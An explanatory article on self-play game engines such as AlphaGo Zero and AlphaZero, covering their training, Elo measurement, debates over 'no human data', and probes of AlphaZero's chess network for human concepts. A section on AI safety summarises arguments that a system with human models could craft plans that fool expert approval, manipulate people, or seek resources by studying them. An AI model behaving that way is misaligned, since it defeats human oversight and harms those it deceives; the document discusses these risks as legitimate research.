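# Self-play game engines trained without human data: what they learn and whether they model people

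## Human-free training and the reason to test it

A self-play game engine is a program that learns a game by playing against copies of itself. Its designers supply the rules, a neural network and a method of searching ahead, and the program generates its own practice games and learns from them. Training is human-free if it uses no record of human behaviour at any point. The best-known examples come from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and reached superhuman strength at Go within days. Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to AlphaZero, a single algorithm for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

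Most AI systems in wide use learn from human text, images or recordings, which makes it hard to say which of their abilities depend on that material. A self-play engine learns from games against itself instead. Researchers can examine the trained network for knowledge of the game that people share, knowledge that people lack, and any sign that it models people.

### The AlphaZero training loop

The engine is built around one neural network, which takes a position, s, and produces two outputs that depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. The policy, p, gives a probability for each possible next move. The value, v, estimates the result of the game for the player to move, as a number from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). Before training, the parameters are random, so both outputs are arbitrary.

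During training the program never plays straight from the policy. For every move it first runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. *Minibal* (2026), a paper on game-playing programs, divides the general method into four repeated steps: selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation. In selection, the program walks down the tree, and at each position it takes the move a with the highest total Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where

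U(s,a) = k · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move a. P(s,a) is the probability the policy gives the move, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it, the sum runs over every move b available in the position, and the constant k sets how much the search explores. The search may therefore choose a move because it has led to good positions (high Q), or because the policy gives it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it (high U).

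Suppose k is 1 and the search has made 100 visits to a position's moves. Move A has a policy probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, so its total is 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17. Move B has a policy probability of only 0.1, but its average value after 20 visits is 0.15, so its total is about 0.20. The next visit therefore goes to B, and the search begins to correct the network's preference for A.

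Eventually the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree. The program adds it (expansion) and estimates how good it is. Older programs did this by simulation, playing a fast, crude game from there to the end. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero skip the simulation and use the network's value for the new position. Backpropagation then carries the estimate back up the path, updating the average value and visit count of every move along it.

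AlphaGo Zero ran this cycle 1,600 times for each move of its training games, and AlphaZero 800 times. The search then produces a new set of move probabilities, π, in which each move's share is proportional to its visit count raised to a power, N(s,a)^(1/τ). The "temperature" τ controls how strongly the program favours the most-visited move. For the first 30 moves of each AlphaGo Zero training game, τ was 1, so the program sampled moves in proportion to their visits. It also mixed random noise into the policy at the current position. These measures produced more varied positions and let the program try moves that the policy had rated very unlikely.

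The same search chooses moves for both sides until the game ends, when the rules fix the result, z, as −1, 0 or +1. Every position in the game now becomes a training example consisting of s, the search probabilities π, and z as seen by the player to move. Gradient descent, a procedure that shifts the parameters a little at a time in whatever direction reduces a measure of error, then adjusts θ to lower this loss:

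l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the value's squared error. For a position the network valued at 0.4, the term is 1.96 if the player went on to lose and 0.36 if the player won. In the middle term, πᵀ is the list of search probabilities written as a row, so πᵀ log p multiplies each move's search probability by the logarithm of its policy probability and adds up the products. With the minus sign in front, the term is smallest when the policy p matches the search probabilities π exactly. The last term, c‖θ‖², is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant c (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero). This regularisation term penalises large parameters, which makes the network less likely to memorise its examples.

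The program then plays new games with the updated network and repeats the cycle. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the gain from each round as small. The gains accumulate because the search usually picks much stronger moves than the policy that guides it would pick alone. Learning to imitate the search therefore improves the network, and a better network makes the next search stronger. The game results z tie the training to the actual rules, because the loss rises when the predicted value differs from the actual outcome.

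AlphaGo Zero's designers let a new network start generating the self-play games only after it had won more than 55% of a 400-game contest against the current best network. For AlphaZero, they dropped the contest and always used the latest parameters. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate them.

### Measuring strength

Researchers usually report the strength of such engines as an Elo rating. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

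E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, or roughly three points out of every four games. The formula printed in the AlphaGo Zero paper uses the exponential function instead of the usual power of ten, which would give only 62%. This appears to be an error, since Silver and colleagues equate 200 points with a 75% chance of winning. In the same paper, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network played alone, always choosing the policy's most probable move.

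Elo figures need some care because frequent draws reduce the differences between players' ratings. For the final evaluation of AlphaZero, Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), matched it over 1,000 games against Stockfish, the champion conventional chess program of 2016. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Its 57% score corresponds to an Elo lead of only about 52 points.

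A rating also depends on the pool of players used to calculate it. AlphaGo's ratings would have been unrealistically high if its designers had computed them only from games among its own versions, so they added its matches against two human professionals, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. An engine's rating summarises its results against its pool, so it is weaker evidence of how the engine would do against an opponent who plays unlike anyone in that pool.

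### Three meanings of "no human data"

People use the phrase for several claims at once, and an engine can satisfy one of them while failing another.

In the narrowest sense, "without human data" means without records of human games. This is true of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, whereas the original AlphaGo began by learning to predict the moves of human experts.

A stronger claim is that people supplied no knowledge of the game. Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's learning *tabula rasa* (from a blank slate), meaning "without domain-specific human knowledge or data". That is nearly right, though people still provided the rules, the search method and a network shaped to fit the board. Meep, an older chess program, learned without human games but had a good deal of human chess knowledge built in. Its designers wrote by hand the features it used to judge a position, and self-play tuned only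 the weight of each feature, starting from random weights. According to Silver and colleagues, Meep beat international masters in 13 of 15 games.

The third claim is that the engine has no human model, meaning no representation of how people in particular think, choose or err. The other two claims don't settle this one. In 2017, Stockfish scored positions with hand-written terms for material, pawn structure, king safety and many other features. Those terms contained a lot of human knowledge about chess but didn't describe how people play it. Conversely, an engine trained without human games might still predict many human moves correctly, simply because strong engines and strong players often choose the same move. Such agreement would be weak evidence of a human model, and success at predicting human mistakes would be better evidence.

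### What the engine assumes about its opponent

Self-play can do without a human model in chess and Go because of a mathematical property of these games. They are two-player zero-sum games: whatever one player gains, the other loses. Write u(x, y) for the average payoff to one player who follows strategy x against an opponent who follows strategy y, where a strategy may include random choices. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, applies to every finite game of this kind and states that

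max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)] = V

The left side is the most that a player can secure against an opponent who makes the most damaging reply. The right side is the lowest result the opponent can hold that player to. Since the two are equal, the player has a strategy that guarantees an average of at least V no matter what the opponent does (*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, 2020). If both players follow such strategies, neither gains by changing only their own, so the pair is an equilibrium. In a balanced game V is zero, so a player with an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average to anyone. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, attribute the success of self-play without human data in chess, Go and poker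 to this guarantee.

The guarantee is limited because equilibrium play gives up any extra wins that could come from modeling the opponent. A rock-paper-scissors player who throws each option a third of the time breaks even on average, even against an opponent who always throws rock. A player who knew about that habit would win every round by throwing paper.

Real engines also only approximate an equilibrium. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that self-play provably converges to one in zero-sum games where both players see everything, but can cycle in games with hidden information, such as poker. Even where the proof applies, it does not guarantee that a particular network has converged after nine hours of training, so an opponent may still find positions that the network misjudges.

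The argument fails altogether outside zero-sum games. Where players must cooperate, many conventions may work equally well, and people use only a few of them. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example. Agents that learned to communicate purely by self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English, even with more computing power.

In one sense, every engine of this type has an opponent model, because its search uses the engine's own policy to choose the other side's moves. Murphy describes doing this in chess by swapping the two sides' pieces in the description of the board and then applying the same policy. Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers (2022) explain in *BRExIt* that a standard search of this kind therefore assumes that everyone plays as the engine does, and that with unlimited search the assumed opponent becomes perfectly rational.

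An alternative to the standard method takes the move probabilities at the opponent's turns from a model of the actual opponent. In Connect4, it learned to play better against fixed opponents than the standard method did in the same computing time, so knowledge of the opponent had some value even in a simple zero-sum game. AlphaZero has no such component. Its network would have to form a model of humans on its own, from games no human played, and it is hard to see what in the training would reward that.

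### Why AI safety researchers care

Whether a capable system needs a model of people is an open question in AI safety. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for caution about designs for artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities at or above the human level) that contain human models. They meant both models of what people want or approve of and models that imitate human thought and behaviour.

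Kumar and Garrabrant's leading argument for avoiding human models is that they make people's checks on a system less independent. Suppose a city has a system design its public transport, and experts approve the plan. If the system knows a lot about transport and little about people, the plan is probably good. If it also has an accurate model of what people approve of, it may have found a plan that appeals to the experts but serves passengers badly, so their approval is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, whose mark increasingly measures skill at exams. They concede that the problem doesn't vanish without human models, because engineers who keep rejecting and repairing a system until its output looks right also select for output that fools them. But they think this pressure is much weaker.

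They also worry that a programming error that makes a system pursue the wrong goal seems more dangerous if the goal refers to human preferences. In their toy example, a reversed sign would make a system built to satisfy people's preferences work against them, whereas the same error in a puzzle-solver is a much smaller problem. A good psychological model of people would also help a faulty system manipulate them, because it could predict which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. If a system accurately encodes human values and acts on them, outsiders can extract concessions from it by threatening those values.

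More speculatively, a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system built to predict people might develop agent-like parts with goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models make such parts only slightly more likely.

They do not present the case as decisive. It is hard to specify a useful task without referring to people, and even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever set them. By that standard chess and Go do too, since people shaped the rules for people to play. Still, they suggest steering AI towards kinds of training less likely to produce human models, and they judge that a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to develop one than a system trained on human text and video. They offer no experiment to test this, and self-play engines are about the closest thing to one.

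Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, argued the other side in a conversation with Garrabrant in February 2021. His main objection was that avoiding human models means giving up much of the supervision of how a system reasons, which he thought could add a great deal of safety. When people supervise a system's reasoning and not just its answers, their feedback carries information about them, and the system is likely to learn about them to satisfy that feedback.

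He also doubted that systems ignorant of people could do enough useful work, and he argued that the task usually matters more than the source of the feedback, since sales work requires a model of people and physics mostly doesn't. He didn't expect a very capable system to stay ignorant, either. If it had goals and could use more resources, it would have a reason to study the people around it, and it might learn quickly.

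By then Garrabrant's own reasons had shifted towards monitoring. He thought researchers might learn to distinguish a system that is reasoning about physics from one that is reasoning about people. He had no such hope of telling whether a system models people to help them or to manipulate them, so he wanted to rule out modelling people altogether. He accepted the drawback that a system that must discover how to reason without human guidance may do so in an alien way that people struggle to follow.

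Game engines can be used to test both the drawback and the benefit of human-free training. If human-like concepts appear even in networks that never trained on a human game, then human-free training need not produce an unreadable system, and the drawback is smaller than Garrabrant feared. If such networks contain no model of human opponents, the benefit is real, at least in games. A good result on one question does not imply a good result on the other, since an engine might contain every concept in the chess manuals and still have no model of a chess player.

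An engine's play gives only indirect evidence about its concepts. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported that AlphaZero had independently arrived at common human openings and at themes such as king safety and pawn structure. But an engine could protect its king well without representing "king safety" anywhere in its network, so researchers also examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes in its internal layers for a given position.

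Researchers' basic tool is the linear probe. They take many thousands of positions, label each one for a concept, such as how exposed the king is, and record the activations a₁, a₂, … , aₙ in one layer. They then fit a weighted sum, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b, to the labels and test it on positions not used in the fitting. They keep the probe simple because a more powerful one might work out the concept itself from the locations of the pieces, and its success would then reveal little about the network. For the same reason, a careful study compares the result with a probe of the raw board or of a network with random parameters. Researchers have probed AlphaZero's chess network in this way. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it to choose moves. To test whether it does, researchers have to alter the activations and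 observe whether the play changes.

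## AlphaGo Zero: the same program with and without human games

AlphaGo Zero comes close to a controlled experiment on the effect of training with human data. DeepMind trained one network by self-play and another of the same design on records of human games. It then compared how well the two played, how often they predicted a professional's move, and how well they predicted who would win.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by holding or surrounding more of the board at the end.

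### How the comparison worked

The self-play network had 20 residual blocks, which are pairs of layers whose output is added back to their input, which keeps a very deep network trainable. It trained for three days on 4.9 million games against itself. The human-trained network spent three days on games from KGS, an online Go server. It learned to give probability 1 to the move the person had played, whereas the self-play network learned to match the search probabilities π. Silver and colleagues also cut the weight of the human-trained network's value term to a hundredth, because earlier networks had tended to memorise the results of their training games.

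Amateurs played the KGS games. Professional games, from a collection called GoKifu, served only to test the two networks.

The two networks differed in more than the source of their data. The self-play network learned to imitate moves chosen by a 1,600-step search, and those moves got better as the network did. The human-trained network imitated a fixed set of amateur moves, with no further training that could improve on them. A cleaner test would start one program with human games and another without them, then train both through self-play.

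### Playing strength

The human-trained player was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero, trained by self-play, overtook it within 24 hours. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero had also passed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had taken several months to train and had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. After 72 hours DeepMind played the two programs against each other under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match. AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 using 4 of Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

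That score is weak evidence about the effect of human games, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older network design, hand-written input features and a search that played positions out to the end. Silver and Hassabis gave most of the credit to the new training algorithm. But when Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games, residual blocks added over 600 Elo points, and merging the separate policy and value networks into one added roughly another 600. By the Elo formula, a lead of 1,200 points means an expected score of 99.9%, so the better network might have produced a rout by itself.

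AlphaGo Master is a fairer opponent because it used the same network architecture, learning algorithm and search method as AlphaGo Zero, but learned from human games before starting self-play. In January 2017 it beat leading professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, with 40 blocks and 40 days of training, beat Master 89–11. Their ratings differed by 327 points, which implies a similar score of about 87 wins in 100 games.

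Even this match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games, because Master also kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-written features and playouts. It shows that human games weren't needed to reach the highest level of play achieved by then. It gives weaker support to Silver and colleagues' suggestion, in their introduction, that human data may impose a ceiling. If Master had such a ceiling, it was well above the level of the best human players.

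### Predicting professional games

On the professional test games, the three networks scored as follows.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error on results |
|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, 20 blocks, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

A prediction counts as correct if the network gave its highest probability to the move the professional played. The error is the average of (z − v)²/4, where z is the actual result and v the network's value. A network that rated every position as even would score 0.25.

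So the weaker player was better at predicting human moves. Predicting a professional's move draws on knowing which moves are good, which a network can learn from self-play, and knowing which of several reasonable moves people tend to prefer. A network can learn those preferences from human games even when they have nothing to do with winning. The human-trained network's lead of 5.3 percentage points probably comes largely from learning these preferences.

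The 49% is arguably the more striking number. A player in the opening has more than 300 legal moves, yet a network that had never seen a human game chose the professional's move about half the time. Most likely, both were looking for good moves and often found the same ones. Silver and colleagues read the five-point gap as a sign that AlphaGo Zero "may be learning a strategy that is qualitatively different to human play". That may be true, but a gap that small in first choices can't establish it. Where the network and the professional differed, their moves may have been almost equally good, and the measure ignores whether the professional's move was the network's second choice or its fiftieth.

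Strength itself does not seem to reduce agreement either. The 40-block network was the strongest of the three, and it matched professionals' moves more often than the smaller self-play network did. Changing the training target from human moves to the search's moves lowered agreement. In the comparison of network designs, merging the policy and value networks also made the program much stronger while slightly lowering its accuracy on professional moves, even though every network in that comparison had learned from the same self-play games.

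The results column is harder to interpret because the paper contradicts itself. The main text of the authors' manuscript says that the human-trained network was better at predicting the outcomes of professional games, but the data table at the end gives the self-play network the lower error, 0.177 against 0.207. The table is probably right, since it reports specific figures for each network and data set.

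If so, a network trained only on its own games was better at predicting the winner of a game between people. The human-trained network had some handicaps, including the low weight on its value term and the move from amateur to professional games, which raised its error from 0.185 to 0.207. Still, judging a position doesn't seem to have required any familiarity with the players. The bigger self-play network's error was 0.180, very slightly higher than the smaller one's. The difference may be noise, but it would also be expected if a stronger engine's evaluations depended on a level of play that professionals don't sustain.

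None of these scores is good evidence of a human model. A better test would use only positions where the person made a mistake.

### Does agreement with professionals rise and then fall?

The published figures don't support the idea that self-play passes through a human-like stage, in which agreement with professionals rises as the program learns the basics and then falls as it moves beyond them. AlphaGo Zero's longer run ended with higher agreement than its shorter run, although the longer run's larger network may account for that.

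In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) independently replicated the AlphaZero method for Go at Facebook and released the code, the networks and 20 million self-play games. They tracked how often the network predicted the moves in 1,000 professional games played between 2011 and 2015. This rate levelled off at about 46% after some 125,000 training steps, each of which updated the network on a batch of positions. The program kept getting stronger, and took about a million steps to match an earlier version that had beaten four of the world's top 30 professionals 20–0. Most of the improvement therefore came after the prediction rate had levelled off, and Tian and colleagues report no decline in the rate over that time.

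Tian and colleagues also compared stages of the game. They expected the program to learn endgame moves first, because a search guided by a random network gets reliable information only near the end, where it can count the score. Agreement on the first 60 moves did lag, but agreement on moves 61–120 and 121–180 improved at almost the same rate. They attributed the lag in the opening mostly to a period of overfitting early in training.

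The sequences of moves that AlphaGo Zero preferred did change during training. After 47 hours, its most common corner sequence was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner the opponent has already claimed. Professionals often play this too. AlphaGo Zero later came to prefer a variation that, according to Silver and colleagues, was previously unknown. A program can abandon individual human habits while its overall agreement with people stays level.

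### The Go knowledge it rediscovered

Silver and colleagues examined games from AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run. At three hours, the program captured stones greedily, much as a human beginner does. At ten hours, its favourite corner move was weak. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory, influence (stones placed to command a wide area) and "life and death" (whether a surrounded group can be made safe from capture). A game from hour 70 included several simultaneous battles and a complicated fight over a repeating capture, and White won by half a point.

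During training, the program found five joseki, which are standard corner sequences that professionals study. It also learned opening strategy, endgame technique and the value of keeping the initiative. It learned in roughly the order people do, starting with captures, then safety and territory, and later whole-board judgement.

The evidence for this timeline is fairly loose. The hour given for each joseki is when it first appeared in self-play, which is not necessarily when the program understood it. Across millions of games, random noise in the search will produce many sequences at least once. Silver and colleagues also plotted how often each joseki occurred over time, which is more informative, but their descriptions of the broader concepts rest on expert readings of selected games. They did not probe the network's activations for these concepts.

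### Why ladders came late

Ladders are among the first tactics a human beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only "much later in training", the one clear departure from the human order.

In a ladder, the attacker leaves a stone with only one adjacent empty point. The defender extends onto that point, which gives the chain two empty points, and the attacker fills one. This exchange repeats, and the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. If nothing is in the way, the defender runs into the edge and loses the whole chain. If the chain meets a friendly stone, the defender escapes and the attacker's position is badly weakened. The right decision at the start can therefore depend on one stone at the far side of the board.

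People find this easy because almost every move is forced. A beginner who has seen a few examples can trace the diagonal by eye and check what lies on it.

To study the problem, Tian and colleagues took 100 games with ladders from a server where their earlier version had been playing. They extracted the decisive position from each game and used rotations and reflections to make the set eight times larger. They measured how often the network made a ladder mistake at successive points in training. Its ladder play generally improved, though it worsened each time they reduced the learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment) and then recovered. It still made mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 steps per move to 6,400 reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them.

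The test set is small, and because the positions came from one program's own games, it may overrepresent ladders that such programs find hard. But the weakness also appeared against professionals. During the 20–0 series, the program's estimate of its chances of winning sometimes dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals gained an advantage at those moments but could not keep it.

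Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional layers make ladders hard to learn. A convolutional layer applies the same small pattern detectors at every point of the board, so anything the network learns about one corner carries over to the others. In these networks each detector covers a 3 × 3 patch, and information travels one point further with each layer. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network had 39 such layers in its main body, more than enough to cross a 19-point board, but it has to learn to pass information along a diagonal through many of them. Tian and colleagues think their network memorised particular ladder situations because it had no natural way to represent the general rule.

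Self-play may have made ladders harder to learn, though nobody in these studies tested this. When neither copy of the program can read a ladder, which one wins it is close to random, so the network learns little about ladders from the result of the game. Ladders are also hard to learn in stages. A program can learn to save small groups before large ones, but misreading the eleventh move of a ladder is disastrous even if the program read the first ten correctly.

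Without human games, the program learned much of what people know about Go, but different things were hard for it to learn. How easily it learned something depended on the structure of its network, which people had chosen.

### The human inputs that remained

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that AlphaGo Zero used. The table adds the more general choices the program's designers made, and shows them next to AlphaZero's version for Go.

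| Human input | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Legal moves, their effects and the end of the game | Kept |
| Scoring | Tromp–Taylor rules | Kept |
| Board | Input laid out as a 19 × 19 grid, seen from the side to move | Kept |
| Symmetry | Eight rotations and reflections of each position | Dropped |
| Network | Convolutional layers in residual blocks | Kept |
| Search | MCTS | Kept |
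| Search settings | Tuned for Go | One set for all games, except for the amount of random noise |
| Source of training games | Best network so far, chosen by contest | Latest network |

The Tromp–Taylor scoring rules give a definite result for any final position. Human players usually stop once they agree who owns what, and their scoring methods don't work if a game ends with territory unresolved, as a beginner program's games often do.

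A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, so AlphaGo Zero's designers turned every training position into eight. During the search, they gave the network a randomly chosen version of each position.

AlphaGo Zero's network design and, broadly, its training settings came from image recognition. DeepMind chose an automatic procedure to set the search settings. The procedure looked for the values that made the program play best, and DeepMind repeated it for the larger network.

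Search settings can affect playing strength considerably. Neither DeepMind paper gave the constant that controls exploration in the search (k in the selection formula), so Tian and colleagues had to find a workable value, 1.5, by experiment. They also varied a setting that keeps parallel parts of the search from exploring the same line of play. Against a program using the default value of 1, a program set to 0.1 won 22% of its games, and one set to 5 won 30%.

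AlphaGo Zero lacked some of the aids built into earlier Go programs. Those programs, for example, had a rule against filling in their own "eyes", the enclosed points that keep a group alive. AlphaGo Zero had to learn for itself that this move is usually terrible.

AlphaZero then removed the symmetries and the Go-specific tuning, and still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, so Silver and colleagues had shown that neither was necessary for superhuman Go. Both may still be useful, because AlphaZero trained on 21 million games and AlphaGo Zero on only 4.9 million. AlphaZero may also have benefited from a change in how it chose the source of those games. When Tian and colleagues trained small networks both ways for 12 hours on their own system, the AlphaZero version won 100–0. They attributed this to generating games faster, since no machine had to wait for a contest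 to finish.

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist at New York University, thought that DeepMind had badly overstated its case. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats a mind or a program as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing information, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be minimal, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. AlphaGo Zero is not a blank slate in this sense, because its designers built in the tree search, the convolutional layers, the board and the rules. Many of the designers knew Go well, including Fan Hui, a former European champion.

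Marcus's best evidence is a comparison with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games. That program received only the screen, the score and the available joystick actions. It had no rules, game-specific symmetries or tree search, so it was much nearer to a blank slate. Marcus assumed that it could not have mastered Go without changes, and inferred that AlphaGo Zero was strong partly because of its extra structure. He also suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari program on Go and not reported the failure, but he offered no evidence.

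He is surely right that the structure matters. AlphaGo Zero was far weaker without its search, and its trouble with ladders suggests that the network's design affects what it learns easily. His argument about symmetries is weaker. He took their absence from AlphaZero's chess training as a sign of human judgement about chess, but AlphaZero didn't use them in Go either.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner gives the best reply in *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning* (2023), where he argues that Marcus has set a standard that no serious believer in blank slates ever held. John Locke, the philosopher most associated with the blank slate, thought that people are born without ideas but with faculties such as memory, which let them form ideas from experience. A mind with no structure would learn nothing, however much experience it had. Buckner thinks the useful question is how many built-in concepts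 and special-purpose mechanisms a system needs, and how narrow they are.

By that standard, AlphaGo Zero seems to have started with little knowledge of Go, since nobody gave it a concept of territory, a list of corner sequences or a definition of a ladder. AlphaZero's results support this argument, because the same learning method and type of network also mastered chess and shogi. Silver and colleagues point out that these games suit convolutional layers less well than Go does, since a queen can cross the board in one move and pawns move in only one direction. The exact encoding of moves wasn't critical either, as a simpler one gave almost the same final result in chess and shogi, with slightly slower training.

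Buckner's reply doesn't account for the rules and board shape, which are specific to each game, or for the search's dependence on an exact simulator of what every move will do. Marcus is also right that the results are limited. They show that this approach suffices for two-player games with no chance and no hidden information, and he notes that the program would probably have needed retraining even to play Go on a board of another size. DeepMind's later versions relaxed one of these requirements by learning "without even knowing the rules", according to Communications of the ACM.

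Marcus's objection applies to the second of the three meanings of "no human data", that people supplied no knowledge of the game. It refutes the strongest wording of that claim, such as "without human knowledge" in the title of the AlphaGo Zero paper. It is weaker against the narrower claim that people supplied no knowledge of how to play well, since most of what they did supply described the game or helped the program learn. Marcus accepts the first meaning, that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero needed no library of human games.

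His argument does not affect the third meaning, the absence of a human model, because none of the inputs in the table describes how people choose moves or make mistakes. Marcus expected this to change in other games. He thought Diplomacy, in which players form and break alliances, would require a theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe and intend.

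## AlphaZero's chess network: human concepts found without human games

Most of the evidence about what AlphaGo Zero knew came from watching it play. For chess, a team from DeepMind and Google Brain studied the network itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed AlphaZero's activations for about 200 human chess concepts, at every layer and at many points in training. In 2022 they published a revised version under the same title, with error bars and some extra match results. Their co-author Vladimir Kramnik was world chess champion from 2000 to 2007.

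Other researchers had already found human concepts inside image classifiers and language models, but those networks might have learned the concepts from human-made data. AlphaZero had no such data, which is why *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) calls it an ideal independent test.

### How the probes worked

AlphaZero's chess network has 20 residual blocks, and McGrath and colleagues count each block as one layer. Each layer produces 16,384 activations, 256 for each of the 64 squares. The team trained the network for a million steps and saved copies, called checkpoints, along the way.

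The researchers defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. The "bishop pair", for example, is 1 if the player to move has bishops on both light and dark squares, and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 functions themselves and took another 93 from Stockfish 8, the conventional engine that AlphaZero had beaten. These 93 cover 13 ideas, such as material, mobility, king safety, threats and the total score, which Stockfish calculates separately for each side and stage of the game. People wrote Stockfish's evaluation by hand until version 12 in 2020, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), so a person can read the formula for each of its older terms.

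The positions came from 100,000 human games in the archive of ChessBase, a chess software company. After removing duplicates, the team fitted most probes on 100,000 positions and tested them on another 30,000. For a concept with value cₙ in position n, and a layer with activations zₙ, the probe's prediction is gₙ = w·zₙ + b. The fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

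(1/N) Σ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(Σ|wᵢ| + |b|)

The first part is the average squared error over the N positions. The second is a regularisation term like the one in AlphaZero's loss, except that it pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe also squeezes its output to between 0 and 1.

McGrath and colleagues scored each probe on the test positions by

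r² = 1 − Σ(cₙ − gₙ)² / Σ(cₙ − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value. Suppose the true values in four positions are −2, −1, 1 and 2. Their average is 0, so the bottom sum is 10. A probe that predicts −1, −1, 1 and 1 is off by 1 in two positions, which makes the top sum 2 and r² 0.8. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The scale for yes-or-no concepts is similar: guessing scores 0, and 90% correct scores 0.8.

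A probe can do better on layer 10 than on the board itself, even though the network can't add information about the position, because the form of the information matters. Scrambling a photograph's pixels by a known rule loses no information, but nobody would recognise the picture. When r² rises from one layer to the next, the network has rearranged the information so that a simple weighted sum can recover more of the concept.

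The team therefore compared every result with probes of the raw board and of the untrained network. They also tried random labels, which no probe could predict. They repeated the whole analysis on a second training run, and the concepts developed in much the same way.

### What the probes could read

The broadest label was Stockfish 8's total score, its overall evaluation of the position. The probes recovered almost none of it early in training, but from step 64,000 onwards they recovered it from the network's activations after ten layers with an r² above 0.75.

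That figure is high, but it's weak evidence about human concepts in particular. Stockfish's total score and AlphaZero's value both estimate who is winning, and two good estimates for the same positions will mostly agree, however they are computed.

The narrower labels are better evidence. Probes could detect whether the player was in check, whether they could capture the opposing queen and whether the opponent threatened checkmate. Many concepts were hard to detect until about training step 32,000, after which probe accuracy rose quickly over the early layers and levelled off by about layer 10. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later layers either select moves or compute things that weren't on their list of concepts.

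Several concepts were harder to read from deeper layers. In a well-trained network, the scores for threats, material and imbalance (Stockfish's term for the value of particular combinations of pieces) peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply, so probing only the last layer would have missed these concepts. The network may use this information in an intermediate calculation and then discard it, or re-encode it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

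Other concepts were never readable, such as the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as their only bishop, which human players use to recognise a "bad" bishop. Even the best probe score for this concept was low, and for a few concepts the score stayed near zero throughout. Most of the failures involved pawns. The probe's design may partly explain this, because a side can have eight pawns, and it is hard to track them all with a probe that must keep most of its weights at zero.

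This restriction matters even for simple piece counts. A probe could read either side's material from the raw board, but it could read the difference between the two sides only after the network was trained. The difference between two weighted sums is also a weighted sum, so an unrestricted probe could have read it from the board too. A low score can therefore mean that the information is spread over many activations rather than missing.

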